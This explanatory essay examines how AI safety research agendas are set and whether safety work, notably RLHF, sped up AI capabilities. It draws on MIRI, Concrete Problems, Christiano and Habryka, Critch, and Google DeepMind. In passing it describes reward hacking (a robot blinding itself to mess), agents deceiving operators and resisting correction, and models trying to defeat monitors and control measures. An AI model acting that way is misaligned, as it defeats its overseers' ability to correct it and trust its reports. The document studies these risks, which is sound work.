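# How strategy should shape technical research agendas in AI safety

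## What is a research agenda in AI safety?

A research agenda in AI safety is a set of research problems with an explanation of why solving them would make AI safer. Companies, charities, funders, government institutes and individual researchers all write them. According to *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*, researchers disagree about what the problem is as well as how to solve it, so the field has developed around particular people and organisations, each with its own formulation of the problem and an agenda based on it.

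The reason is an important part of that definition. The *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that makes grants in the area, counts as research outlining a set of technical problems and arguing that solving them would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It also counts arguing that an existing set is misguided. Usage is looser on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field talks. Its *Research Agendas* tag page covers any areas that people are working on or would like others to work on.

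Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with a machine that sets out to cure cancer and does so by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Its designers wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but nobody knows how to write down in full the shared human knowledge needed to interpret that phrase. Timelines are beliefs about when AI will reach a given level of capability. Takeoff is how fast and how smoothly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A person can hold long timelines and still expect a sudden takeoff.

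A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a research result is supposed to reduce harm. For example, many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the consultancy Arb Research, in its 2025 review of the field, gives roughly this theory of change for monitoring them: the text carries signs of what the model intends, so a person or another AI reading it can catch deception or cheating before the harmful output arrives. The review adds that the written steps have to reflect the reasoning that produces the answer, and that training pressure may cause them to diverge from it.

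### The parts of an agenda

A research agenda has six parts, some of which its author may leave unstated. The first is the target system, the kind of AI that the results should make safe, which could be today's chatbots or a machine that nobody yet knows how to build. The second is the failure that the agenda is meant to prevent. The field gives some failures more attention than others. The website of Arb Research's review, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, six that address the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown, and one that addresses the possibility that preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous AI.

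A research agenda can rest mostly on assumptions about the future. "Iterative alignment" is the routine work of adjusting a model's outputs after its main training. The theory of change that Arb Research gives for it consists almost entirely of assumptions: language models may scale to general intelligence, progress stays smooth, alignment proves easier than the relevant capabilities, and models find it hard to deceive without examples to learn from. Researchers working on AI control instead start from the assumption that early powerful models are misaligned and actively trying to defeat safety measures, and study how to get useful work out of them anyway.

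The choice of research also depends on how soon human-level AI is expected. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an interview with the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, suggests that if it is five years away, researchers should focus on only the most essential work, such as making systems more transparent, while thirty years would leave time for theory.

A research agenda in AI safety includes a list of problems, the result that would show each one had been solved, and the people who must adopt that result. It is easy to forget who must adopt the result, but even a good method doesn't make systems safer unless developers use it.

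### Two founding documents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, released its agenda, written by Soares and Fallenstein, in December 2014 with *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Eighteen months later, a group from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a rival of sorts, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which proposed problems that machine learning researchers could start on immediately. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed it as a milestone in setting concrete research objectives.

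| Part | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Target system | A smarter-than-human agent of unknown design | Modern machine learning systems, especially agents that learn from rewards |
| Failure feared | The agent gathers resources, deceives its operators and resists correction | Accidents: harmful behaviour that the designers did not intend |
| Assumptions about the future | Arrival in ten years or a hundred; early smarter-than-human systems may do much of the later research | Learning systems will gain autonomy and act in more complex environments |
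| Problems | Realistic world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, corrigibility, value learning | Side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, distributional shift |
| Test of success | A formal account of the problem the system should solve, and of why it will solve it | Experiments, beginning in toy environments |
| Who must adopt the result | Future designers of superintelligent systems | Machine learning researchers and engineers already at work |

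The 2014 problems look strange given the danger that motivates them. Four of the six concern what would count as reliable reasoning for an agent that is part of the world it models, cannot compute every consequence of what it knows, and may have to judge a successor smarter than itself. Judging a smarter successor is called "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The other two are corrigibility, which means accepting correction, and value learning, which means learning what the operators want.

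MIRI explained on the page for *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that its work is abstract because little is known about how such systems will work, so it would study the concepts most likely to be useful whatever the design. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to computer chess. No program searches the whole tree of possible games, but without the idea of a game tree nobody could justify confidence in a chess program's shortcuts. Researchers can state a problem exactly before anyone builds a machine to solve it, but they can't know why a particular machine will solve it until that machine exists.

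They also left for later any topic that early smarter-than-human systems could safely take over, and left out topics that many other researchers were already working on. Program verification is missing for the second reason, even though they call it crucial. They also preferred tools for designing aligned systems in particular to tools for intelligence in general.

Amodei and colleagues thought that arguing from superintelligence tends to produce imprecise speculation. Their running example is an office cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because going around is slower (a side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might need human judgement that is impractical to ask for often (scalable oversight), try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or apply habits learned in a factory to an office (distributional shift). They propose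 experiments for each problem. For side effects, they suggest an environment where an agent moves a block past vases, with a new random layout in every episode so that it cannot memorise the course. The agent should learn to avoid breaking the vases without being told to. Eventually, the same method should also work in entirely new applications, which is much harder.

Both documents discuss a 2002 report by Bird and Layzell, in which an evolutionary algorithm set to produce an oscillating circuit instead produced a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein take this as proof that testing will never suffice for a system cleverer than its testers, and therefore as a case for theory. Amodei and colleagues treat it as an instance of reward hacking, a kind of failure they propose to provoke in simulation and then try to prevent. Much of this difference arises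 because Soares and Fallenstein were considering a future superintelligence, while Amodei and colleagues were considering a present-day learner.

MIRI's own second agenda is a better comparison, because two documents by different people at different institutions could differ for many reasons. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) kept MIRI's earlier concerns but assumed that advanced systems would resemble current machine learning. Eight topics, including impact measures and ways for a human to oversee a learner that is hard to assess, replaced decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge a fair amount of overlap with *Concrete Problems*. MIRI retitled the 2014 paper to help distinguish its two agendas.

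Changing the target system changed the problems, but it changed the test of success much less. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that, after a certain period, the system makes no significant mistakes, and they rejected any solution that depends on the system failing to think of a particular strategy. This standard is far closer to the 2014 agenda than to the example of a block and some vases. The standard of proof seems to have depended on which failure the researchers feared.

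An early objection to the 2014 approach came from a commenter on the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda*, who doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of machine safety before the capability existed, because the two would have to evolve together. The commenter added that an agenda with no part in capability development might need revising. Soares and Fallenstein had partly conceded the risk in the paper itself, writing that any work done in advance may prove irrelevant, but that the alternative is to attempt all the theory at the last minute.

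### Agendas and lists

*Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2025, resembles a research agenda but is not quite one. Anthropic's Alignment Science team asked its members to describe open problems they thought important, then sorted the answers into categories, including evaluating capabilities and alignment, understanding model cognition, AI control, scalable oversight and adversarial robustness. The team calls the result a "tasting menu" and says it is neither complete nor a list of the directions the team itself is working on.

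The list has several parts of an agenda. It names the failures to prevent, which are mass loss of life and permanent loss of human control. It is also clear about who would use the research, because the team asks what work today AI developers will find useful for making future systems safe. Individual entries come with reasons. But the list lacks an argument that progress on the entries would together produce a safe system. The entries do not even share a view of what the model is like. The entry on personas explores the hypothesis that models behave well because they have adopted the character of a helpful assistant, while the entries on control look for safeguards that would hold even if the model were trying to cause a catastrophe.

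A menu of problems is no worse for lacking a central argument, but the lack changes what a critic can do with it. Showing that one problem is hopeless removes only that problem, whereas refuting an agenda's central argument gives its followers a reason to stop. The line between menus and agendas is blurred. *Concrete Problems* describes itself as covering only "a few" problems, and it counts as an agenda mostly because it claims that the accidents it discusses have general causes that will matter more as systems gain autonomy.

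### Who sets agendas, and with what power

Staff at AI laboratories can try a method on models that outsiders cannot inspect and build it into the next release, so their research choices matter whether or not they publish them. Arb Research's 2025 review lists several safety teams at OpenAI but gives the company's "public alignment agenda" as "None", with a note that one researcher there offers personal views. Managers have less control over research than their positions imply, at least according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the review quotes as saying of researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".

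Funders decide which outside research to pay for. The 2025 *Request for Proposals* from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began by saying that AI was progressing steadily, that many researchers expected human-level AI within a decade, and that such systems might pursue goals nobody gave them. Its fuller version, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, set out research areas, eligibility criteria and the threat models behind them, so applicants saw the funder's assumptions before they wrote a proposal. Funders also influence research by talking to possible grantees. The training programme MATS, on its page *Coefficient Giving*, describes a placement at the funder that includes pitching neglected work to them and drafting sections of future calls. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropy, issued *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* in 2026.

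Government institutes can do research, fund it, and give a topic official standing. The UK's AI Security Institute describes its agenda as a snapshot of current priorities, meant to spur other research bodies to act and to encourage funding. It keeps some of its methods and objectives private because the work is sensitive. In May, the trade association techUK (2025) summarised the priorities as risk areas, better evaluations, and alignment and control.

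The AI Security Institute's alignment team finds research problems by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and looking for gaps in it. The team tries to restate each gap as a well-defined question for an existing field, such as theoretical computer science. It can then recruit people who have never thought about AI risk. The team also funds alignment work, as team member Jacob Pfau explained in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*.

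Non-profits and individuals don't have frontier models and usually don't have much money. Their advantage is that they are free to choose a target system that no company is building, as MIRI did. They rely on persuasion for influence, and it can be very effective. For example, Paul Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and Taylor and colleagues credit conversations with him for some of the topics in MIRI's second agenda.

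These groups are connected. Anthropic helps fund the Alignment Project, a funding programme that the British institute leads with other governments, companies and philanthropies. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* refers applicants looking for ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on control. When one group favours a research direction, the others can quickly come to fund it.

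In the Future of Life Institute interview, Cotton-Barratt classes choosing among research directions as strategic work, along with studying arms races and politics, and separates it from technical work. A research agenda involves both kinds of work, and three claims about how they interact need testing. The broadest is that choosing a direction is a strategic act, because the research may affect which AI systems get built and how soon. The second is that agendas depend on system design, so good answers lose value if developers build a different kind of system. MIRI's two lists lend this some support. The third is that a specific plan can misdirect a field by drawing people, money and habits of thought to a path that later proves wrong, though a vague plan gives researchers nothing definite to work on.

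## Does safety research change which AI gets built, and how soon?

The idea that choosing a research direction is a strategic act owes a lot to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2002 article on existential risks, and at more length in *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued for differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that they arrive in a safer order. For example, a vaccine is far more useful if it exists before the virus gets out. On this view, researchers should ask whether their work will succeed and how it will affect the order in which technologies arrive.

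The main objection is that someone will build any technology that is possible and profitable, so a researcher who holds back achieves nothing. Bostrom accepts much of the premise, conjecturing that unless technological progress stops altogether, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. But this leaves open when they will obtain each one, and in what order. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, shows why this matters using Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as an asteroid strike, which add up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, and step risks, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI, which come all at once. If that AI turned out well, it could remove most of the other risks, so its arrival date changes the total danger even if it is certain to arrive.

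Bostrom also described a complication he called technology coupling. Two technologies are coupled if developing one tends to lead to the other, either because the second needs the first or because it is the obvious next step. His example was whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain in software. Emulation might have some safety advantages over other kinds of AI, but the neuroscience it requires could first let engineers build an AI loosely modelled on the brain, which Bostrom thought worse. Anyone who promotes emulation therefore has to consider both technologies.

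One problem with much safety research is that it also makes AI systems more capable. For example, a system that follows instructions more faithfully is safer in some ways, but it is also a better product. The size of this effect on capabilities is called the research's capability externality.

### How safety work reaches products

Safety research most directly affects which AI gets built, and how soon, by making systems usable. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI and saw some of this himself, traces several products back to research that the people doing it regarded as alignment. In 2021 an OpenAI team was building WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet, partly in the belief that being able to look things up would make a model more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined for that reason. ChatGPT, which one researcher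 from that period described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", inherited many of WebGPT's ideas and, as Ngo understands it, much of its code.

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had a similar history. Its developers presented it as a way to improve the alignment of dialogue systems. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said that the raw models were not very compelling to talk to, and that a real chatbot needed training on human feedback. For Anthropic's first paper, researchers wanted to make an assistant helpful, honest and harmless, but they had to build one first because there was no such assistant to improve.

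The second route is publication, since anyone can use a published method for any purpose. Some researchers have kept quiet for this reason, and MIRI made non-disclosure its default. Ngo believes that a pseudonymous researcher, Janus, avoided publicising chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering) more than a year before it became mainstream. A commenter on his post recalls a retreat in early 2023 at which a research group discussed giving language models scratchpads and better supporting software. The group didn't write up these ideas because they seemed such easy ways to increase capabilities. According to the commenter, the group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Other people developed the ideas anyway, so staying silent at most delayed them, by an unknown amount of time.

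Safety researchers can also make a design more credible. In 2018 and 2019 DeepMind's leaders mostly favoured agents that learn in games and simulated worlds. Then Geoffrey Irving joined DeepMind. He was a safety researcher who had worked on language models at OpenAI, and he argued that language already contains much of what people know about the world. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, whom Ngo quotes, writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance at DeepMind". In 2020 Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. People at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer path to general intelligence than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

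Ngo suspects that this argument was mostly a rationalisation, because the same people went on to add reinforcement learning to their language models. That inference seems too quick, since someone could sincerely think that a language model with a little reinforcement learning is safer than an agent trained only by reinforcement learning. But a safety argument can help advance a design even when the people making it are sincere.

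Gwern Branwen points out in *Is OpenAI OK?* that if safety research often advances capabilities, a company that wants capabilities should hire safety researchers. He meant this as a warning to companies that were losing their safety researchers, but it also implies that commercial money will tend to favour the safety research that advances capabilities the most.

### The dispute over human feedback

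The most debated case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, and a second model learns from these judgments to predict what people will like. Developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Nobody has to write down what makes an answer good, so the method appealed to people who worried that human values are hard to specify.

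Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, defended it two months after ChatGPT appeared. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he says he always expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action and because a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. He wanted to work on those problems, but most machine learning researchers he talked to at the time thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong afterwards. He thought that getting the basic method to work would give them a reason to care.

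Christiano also argues that researchers learn more about failures by building a system than by predicting them, and that more ambitious proposals use the same parts as RLHF. For example, debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, also needs a model that can learn from an expensive overseer's verdicts. He thinks a safety community that avoided anything useful to industry would have little engineering experience and so be bad at putting its own ideas into practice.

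Christiano gives two answers to the charge that his work on RLHF sped up dangerous AI. The first is that the effect was small, because imitation learning, where the model copies good examples, worked nearly as well, and safety researchers were a small share of the people pushing the field forward. In a footnote he added later, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by "a few days". The second is that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer and then caught up abruptly. The field calls this kind of unused potential, which can later turn into sudden progress, an overhang. He would rather training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since cheap runs leave room for a rapid increase in spending.

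Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, was unconvinced. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it started a race between Microsoft and Google. Christiano replied that ChatGPT's impact came from its free, convenient chat window and from the public not having noticed how good the models had become. He thought that a model trained on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect, and that the public would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

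The two came closer once they put numbers on it. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, on a very broad definition, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected this money to go more directly towards building general intelligence than most AI spending, and because there was some chance that the release had changed the race dramatically. He was at least as worried about the number of companies entering the field, which an estimate in weeks doesn't measure.

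Evidence on what RLHF itself contributed is poor. OpenAI trained two closely related models, one on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly and its successor with full RLHF. Christiano considered the difference between them real but modest. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that the two might also have learned from different underlying data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which behaved so erratically that he called it economically unviable. He believed Sydney had been trained with the next best alternative to RLHF, but he relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had made it.

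Ngo adds that OpenAI's human labellers preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. He thinks the larger model had supervised training, which would make this a direct answer to Christiano. He also passes on a colleague's caveat that the smaller model had probably overfitted to the labellers' tastes, since it was trained on their ratings. All of this suggests that RLHF made chatbots noticeably better, but it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT would have failed without it.

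Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would obviously have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman had safety motives too, and might have avoided the method if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. He wanted to see an unconnected company develop it. Later history partly supports him. DeepMind trained a chatbot on human feedback, but Irving, who led its development, had worked on the same method at OpenAI. Ngo concludes that the people most likely to have done the work instead also had alignment motives, and were justifying their own work by saying that someone else would do it.

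This is a strong reply to the claim that technologies arrive anyway, at least for this technology over a few years, but it is weaker for AI in general. Christiano points out that ordinary natural-language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design all these models use, and that the OpenAI researcher who first trained one to predict large amounts of text had no connection to alignment.

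Ngo's reassessment is more damaging where it goes beyond RLHF. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, pushed to scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly on the grounds that alignment research needed stronger models. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this internally. But Christiano had already conceded in the 2023 comments that the best argument for a negative impact was that safety-minded people had helped train language models, rather than RLHF. If that is right, much of the argument has been about RLHF when its effect was the smaller one.

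Ngo also criticizes the overhang defence. Safety researchers used it to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that some other bottleneck would slow progress later. If people speed up every input, no bottleneck remains. Ngo says he isn't confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, but he objects that arguments about differential progress are so flexible that people can use them to defend whatever they already wanted to do.

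### Assessing a direction in advance

It would be more useful to predict such effects. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) briefly discuss the possible side effects of 29 directions in AI research. They borrowed the idea from computer scientists who wanted peer reviewers to require authors to discuss the harms their work might do. Those scientists compared the usual practice to medical researchers writing only about the benefits of a treatment. Critch and Krueger included directions with possible bad effects, because excluding them would have left "a very empty document". One danger they raise is that a safety technique may work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones, and meanwhile create a false sense of security.

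Critch and Krueger decline to rank the directions or forecast which harms will happen, and they call their method highly rudimentary. A researcher can use it to notice a risk, but not to judge whether the risk outweighs the benefit.

Later in 2020, Critch gave ten research areas scores out of ten for how helpful further work on each would be in reducing existential risk from AI. He calls the scores entirely subjective. Seven of the scores show the pattern.

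| Research area | Helpfulness | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning (includes RLHF) | 1/10 | Mostly helps companies model consumers and release products sooner |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 | Companies need it to sell products, so they will do it anyway |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | Mostly helps companies deploy fleets of interacting machines |
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | Could help or harm, depending on the application |
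| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | Makes researchers think about real people |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7/10 | Needed to hold a fast, automated economy to account |
| Interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) | 8/10 | Makes it feasible for governments to demand transparency |

Two ideas explain most of these scores. The first is that companies release a system when it works well enough, so research that makes it work better brings the release forward and leaves less time for international treaties. Critch applies this argument to alignment as a whole. The second is that research can make a political demand legitimate. A company can tell a government that a requirement is technically impossible, but that claim is much harder to maintain once computer scientists have published a way to meet the requirement. Interpretability scores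 well because it narrows the gap between what policymakers want and what engineers believe they can deliver. Credibility helped language models at DeepMind, and it can also help regulation.

Critics of the first idea questioned how companies decide when to release a system. If a company waits until reliability reaches a fixed level, better research changes the release date but not the reliability of the released system. If the company instead weighs reliability against speed and releases when the total is high enough, better reliability research gives the public a more reliable system, though perhaps a slower one. Real companies probably do some of each. Critics of the second idea noted that meeting a demand such as "chatbots must not deceive people into thinking they are human" requires turning it into a training signal and then getting the system to comply in situations it has never seen.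 Those are the problems of preference learning and robustness, the two areas at the bottom of the table. This objection seems a serious difficulty for the scores, because it uses Critch's own standard.

Critch wrote in 2020 that he was worried preference learning was about to take off, much as he had worried about deep learning in 2011. He could easily have been wrong, but he was right, and ChatGPT appeared two years later. He also expected interpretability to become much less neglected by 2030, because companies would want it for product development. He said he might lose enthusiasm for it if that happened, so a score of this kind applies to a particular year.

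*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) asks researchers to examine individual projects rather than whole areas. A researcher fills in a sheet of questions about how the work would reduce existential risk and how it might speed up general capabilities. The central test is whether the work improves safety more than it improves capabilities. A project that makes models safer mainly by making them better at everything can fail this test. The sheet relies on researchers to answer honestly, and Ngo's history gives some reason to doubt that they judge the side effects of their own work well.

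In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace some of that judgement with measurement. They collected the results of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that best captures the differences between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the results on each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means that more capable models nearly always do better on the safety benchmark, so results will improve as companies build stronger models, whether or not anyone works on safety.

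Ren and colleagues found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness, knowledge about ethics and how much people like a chatbot's answers, correlated strongly with general capability. Tests of social bias correlated weakly. For hazardous knowledge about weapons, the correlation was strongly negative because more capable models knew more. Presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress is called "safetywashing". They recommended that safety researchers concentrate on properties that do not improve with general capability.

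However, the method tests benchmarks rather than research directions. Truthfulness may rise with capability across existing models even if a particular technique makes a model more truthful without making it more capable. A high correlation also shows only that a property may need less dedicated research, not that it is unimportant. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations are best treated as describing that generation.

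### A worked example

Suppose companies will deploy a powerful AI system in ten years, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A new safety method would cut the risk to 18%. But the method also makes the system more useful, so companies deploy the system a year earlier. Whether the method helps depends on what safety researchers would have achieved in the lost year.

Other safety work in that year would have reduced the risk by *r* percentage points. With the method, deployment comes after nine years and the risk is 20 + *r* − 2 percent, which is more than 20 percent if *r* is more than 2.

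| Value of the lost year (*r*) | Risk with the method | Change from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19% | 1 point better |
| 2 points | 20% | None |
| 4 points | 22% | 2 points worse |

McAleese's estimates put *r* at roughly one percentage point a year. He guesses that a superintelligent AI created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment would take about 50 years to solve. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain. If they are about right, the method in the example is worth having.

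At one point of risk per year, losing sixteen weeks, Habryka's upper estimate, adds 16/52 of a point, or about 0.3. Losing one week, Christiano's lower estimate, adds about 0.02. By either estimate, RLHF would have needed to reduce the risk by only a fraction of a point to make up for the time lost through ChatGPT, even if it was entirely responsible for the release. These calculations leave out the extra competitors that worried Habryka.

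If the AI turns out well, its earlier arrival also spares the world a year of exposure to other dangers. McAleese puts the total natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 of a point per year, which is too small to matter. Risks from other human technologies are larger. If they came to half a point a year, the method would do harm only if the lost year were worth more than 2.5 points. Proposals to slow AI development rest on the same comparison.

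The hardest part is estimating which year of safety research is lost. McAleese expects alignment research to become more relevant as advanced AI approaches, because researchers will know better which techniques it uses. Christiano similarly expects most of the effective safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous and researchers can study their failures directly. If so, research in the final year before deployment may reduce risk by far more than one percentage point. A method that removes the last obstacle to deployment eliminates that year, while one that speeds up the whole field a decade earlier may eliminate only a year of work on weak models and leave the final period as long as before. If losing a final year adds five points of risk and losing an early year adds half a point, the risk in the example is 23% with the first method and 18.5% with the second.

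The claim that someone else would have invented the method anyway also changes the calculation, and it is less reassuring than its defenders tend to assume. Suppose another company would have invented the method two years later. The inventor then gets no credit for the two-point reduction, because the method would have existed by deployment either way. Inventing it earlier may still bring deployment forward, and it lets researchers start sooner on whatever the method makes possible. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued to Christiano that if others would have done RLHF regardless, his work had made no difference. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

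That reply makes the case for early RLHF depend heavily on the research that followed it, which has a disappointing record. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that he had expected debate and related methods to start working on fairly small models, and had underestimated the necessary size by roughly a factor of a hundred. He thought the best argument against the work's impact was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches suited to smaller models. Ngo wrote three years later that, to a first approximation, the next step never came.

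## How do beliefs about the future of AI constrain a research plan?

Christiano's case for RLHF depended partly on his belief that debate would work on fairly small models. Every research agenda depends on beliefs like this. When researchers write these beliefs down, other people can check them and work out which parts of the plan would fail if one proved false.

In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's safety team listed five assumptions about how AI will develop, with evidence for each, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They concentrate on misuse, where a person uses the system to do harm, and misalignment, where the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not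 intend.

With most technologies, engineers can wait for a problem to appear and then fix it, but they can't do this for harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole. Researchers therefore have to prepare before they have good evidence, and they may prepare for the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues work now on risks from capabilities they can already foresee, and defer other risks until someone knows how the relevant capabilities will arise. They use their assumptions to decide which risks to defer.

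### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will continue, meaning that companies will keep building advanced AI through learning and search, with ever more computation and data and more efficient algorithms. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis of electricity, chips, data and processing delays, which found that this growth could continue until 2030, when a training run could be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Any rival approach would have to compete with years of investment in equipment and skills, and they know of none that comes close to doing so.

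Much of their agenda follows from this assumption. Training a system requires a signal that separates good actions from bad ones, and people may be unable to provide it once the system's actions are too sophisticated for them to judge. Shah and colleagues therefore work on amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI, as in debate. These judgements will be expensive and will cover only situations that come up in training. So they also look for training situations that make a model fail, and work on monitoring in which a cheap system checks everything and passes only the most suspicious cases to an expensive one.

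The assumption that AI will keep advancing within the current paradigm could fail in two ways. If progress stalls, much of this research will lose its relevance, but the danger will also shrink. If a new paradigm takes over, the danger will remain and many of the plans will no longer fit. Shah and colleagues say that they would then have to reconsider their whole approach. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, is already preparing for a new paradigm. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, he told Shapira about his research on "brain-like" AGI, which he expects to be far more ruthless than today's chatbots. If he is right, methods that work only on language models may be of little use.

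Shah and colleagues also assume that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, while the highest any person has reached is 2882. At that gap the program should score 98.8% against the person. Chess is a narrow task, but AI systems are becoming more general, and Shah and colleagues found no reason in principle why progress would stop at human level. Their assumption rules out a plan that relies on human reviewers alone. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking that safety requires, so people will need efficient ways to check it. If AI did stop at human level, experts could understand any single output and amplified oversight would matter less, but many fast copies of a system could still produce more than people could read.

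Shah and colleagues are very uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. The forecasts they review vary widely. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, and in a 2023 survey the date was 2047. Forecasters also have a poor record. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel prize, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

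Because AGI might come soon, Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures that developers can put in place quickly whenever they need them. This favours methods that fit the current training pipeline and leaves out research that could take many years, such as agent foundations, the science of deep learning, and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system behaves as specified). They still think somebody should invest in this slower work, because it could make AI safer in the end.

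A belief that AGI is plausible by 2030 is not enough to justify choosing the anytime approach. Suppose a theoretical project would take fifteen years and then cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, while a method available now would cut it by three. If there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives before the theory is ready, the theory is still worth seven points on average. It is the better choice unless that chance exceeds 70%. The anytime approach makes more sense for a company that might build AGI within five years, because it will need a method it can use by then. Shah and colleagues defend their focus as appropriate for a frontier developer's main approach. A university with the same beliefs about timelines could reasonably choose the theory.

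AI might also speed up its own development. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that automated research will produce better AI, which will do more research, and so on. They use a simple growth model from economics to show what this depends on. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *I*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

Here *θ* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and *β* measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips *c*, then *I* = *cA*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Progress therefore speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β* and slows down if *λ* is smaller.

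For example, if *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, efficiency becomes infinite in under four years, though physical limits would prevent this. If *β* is 1.2 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer. Shah and colleagues report estimates of *λ*/*β* for several kinds of software. The estimate for computer chess was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which suggests a slowdown. In other areas, such as computer vision, the median was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model leaves out the computation that experiments need, so it may overstate the acceleration, but it also leaves out growth in the number of chips.

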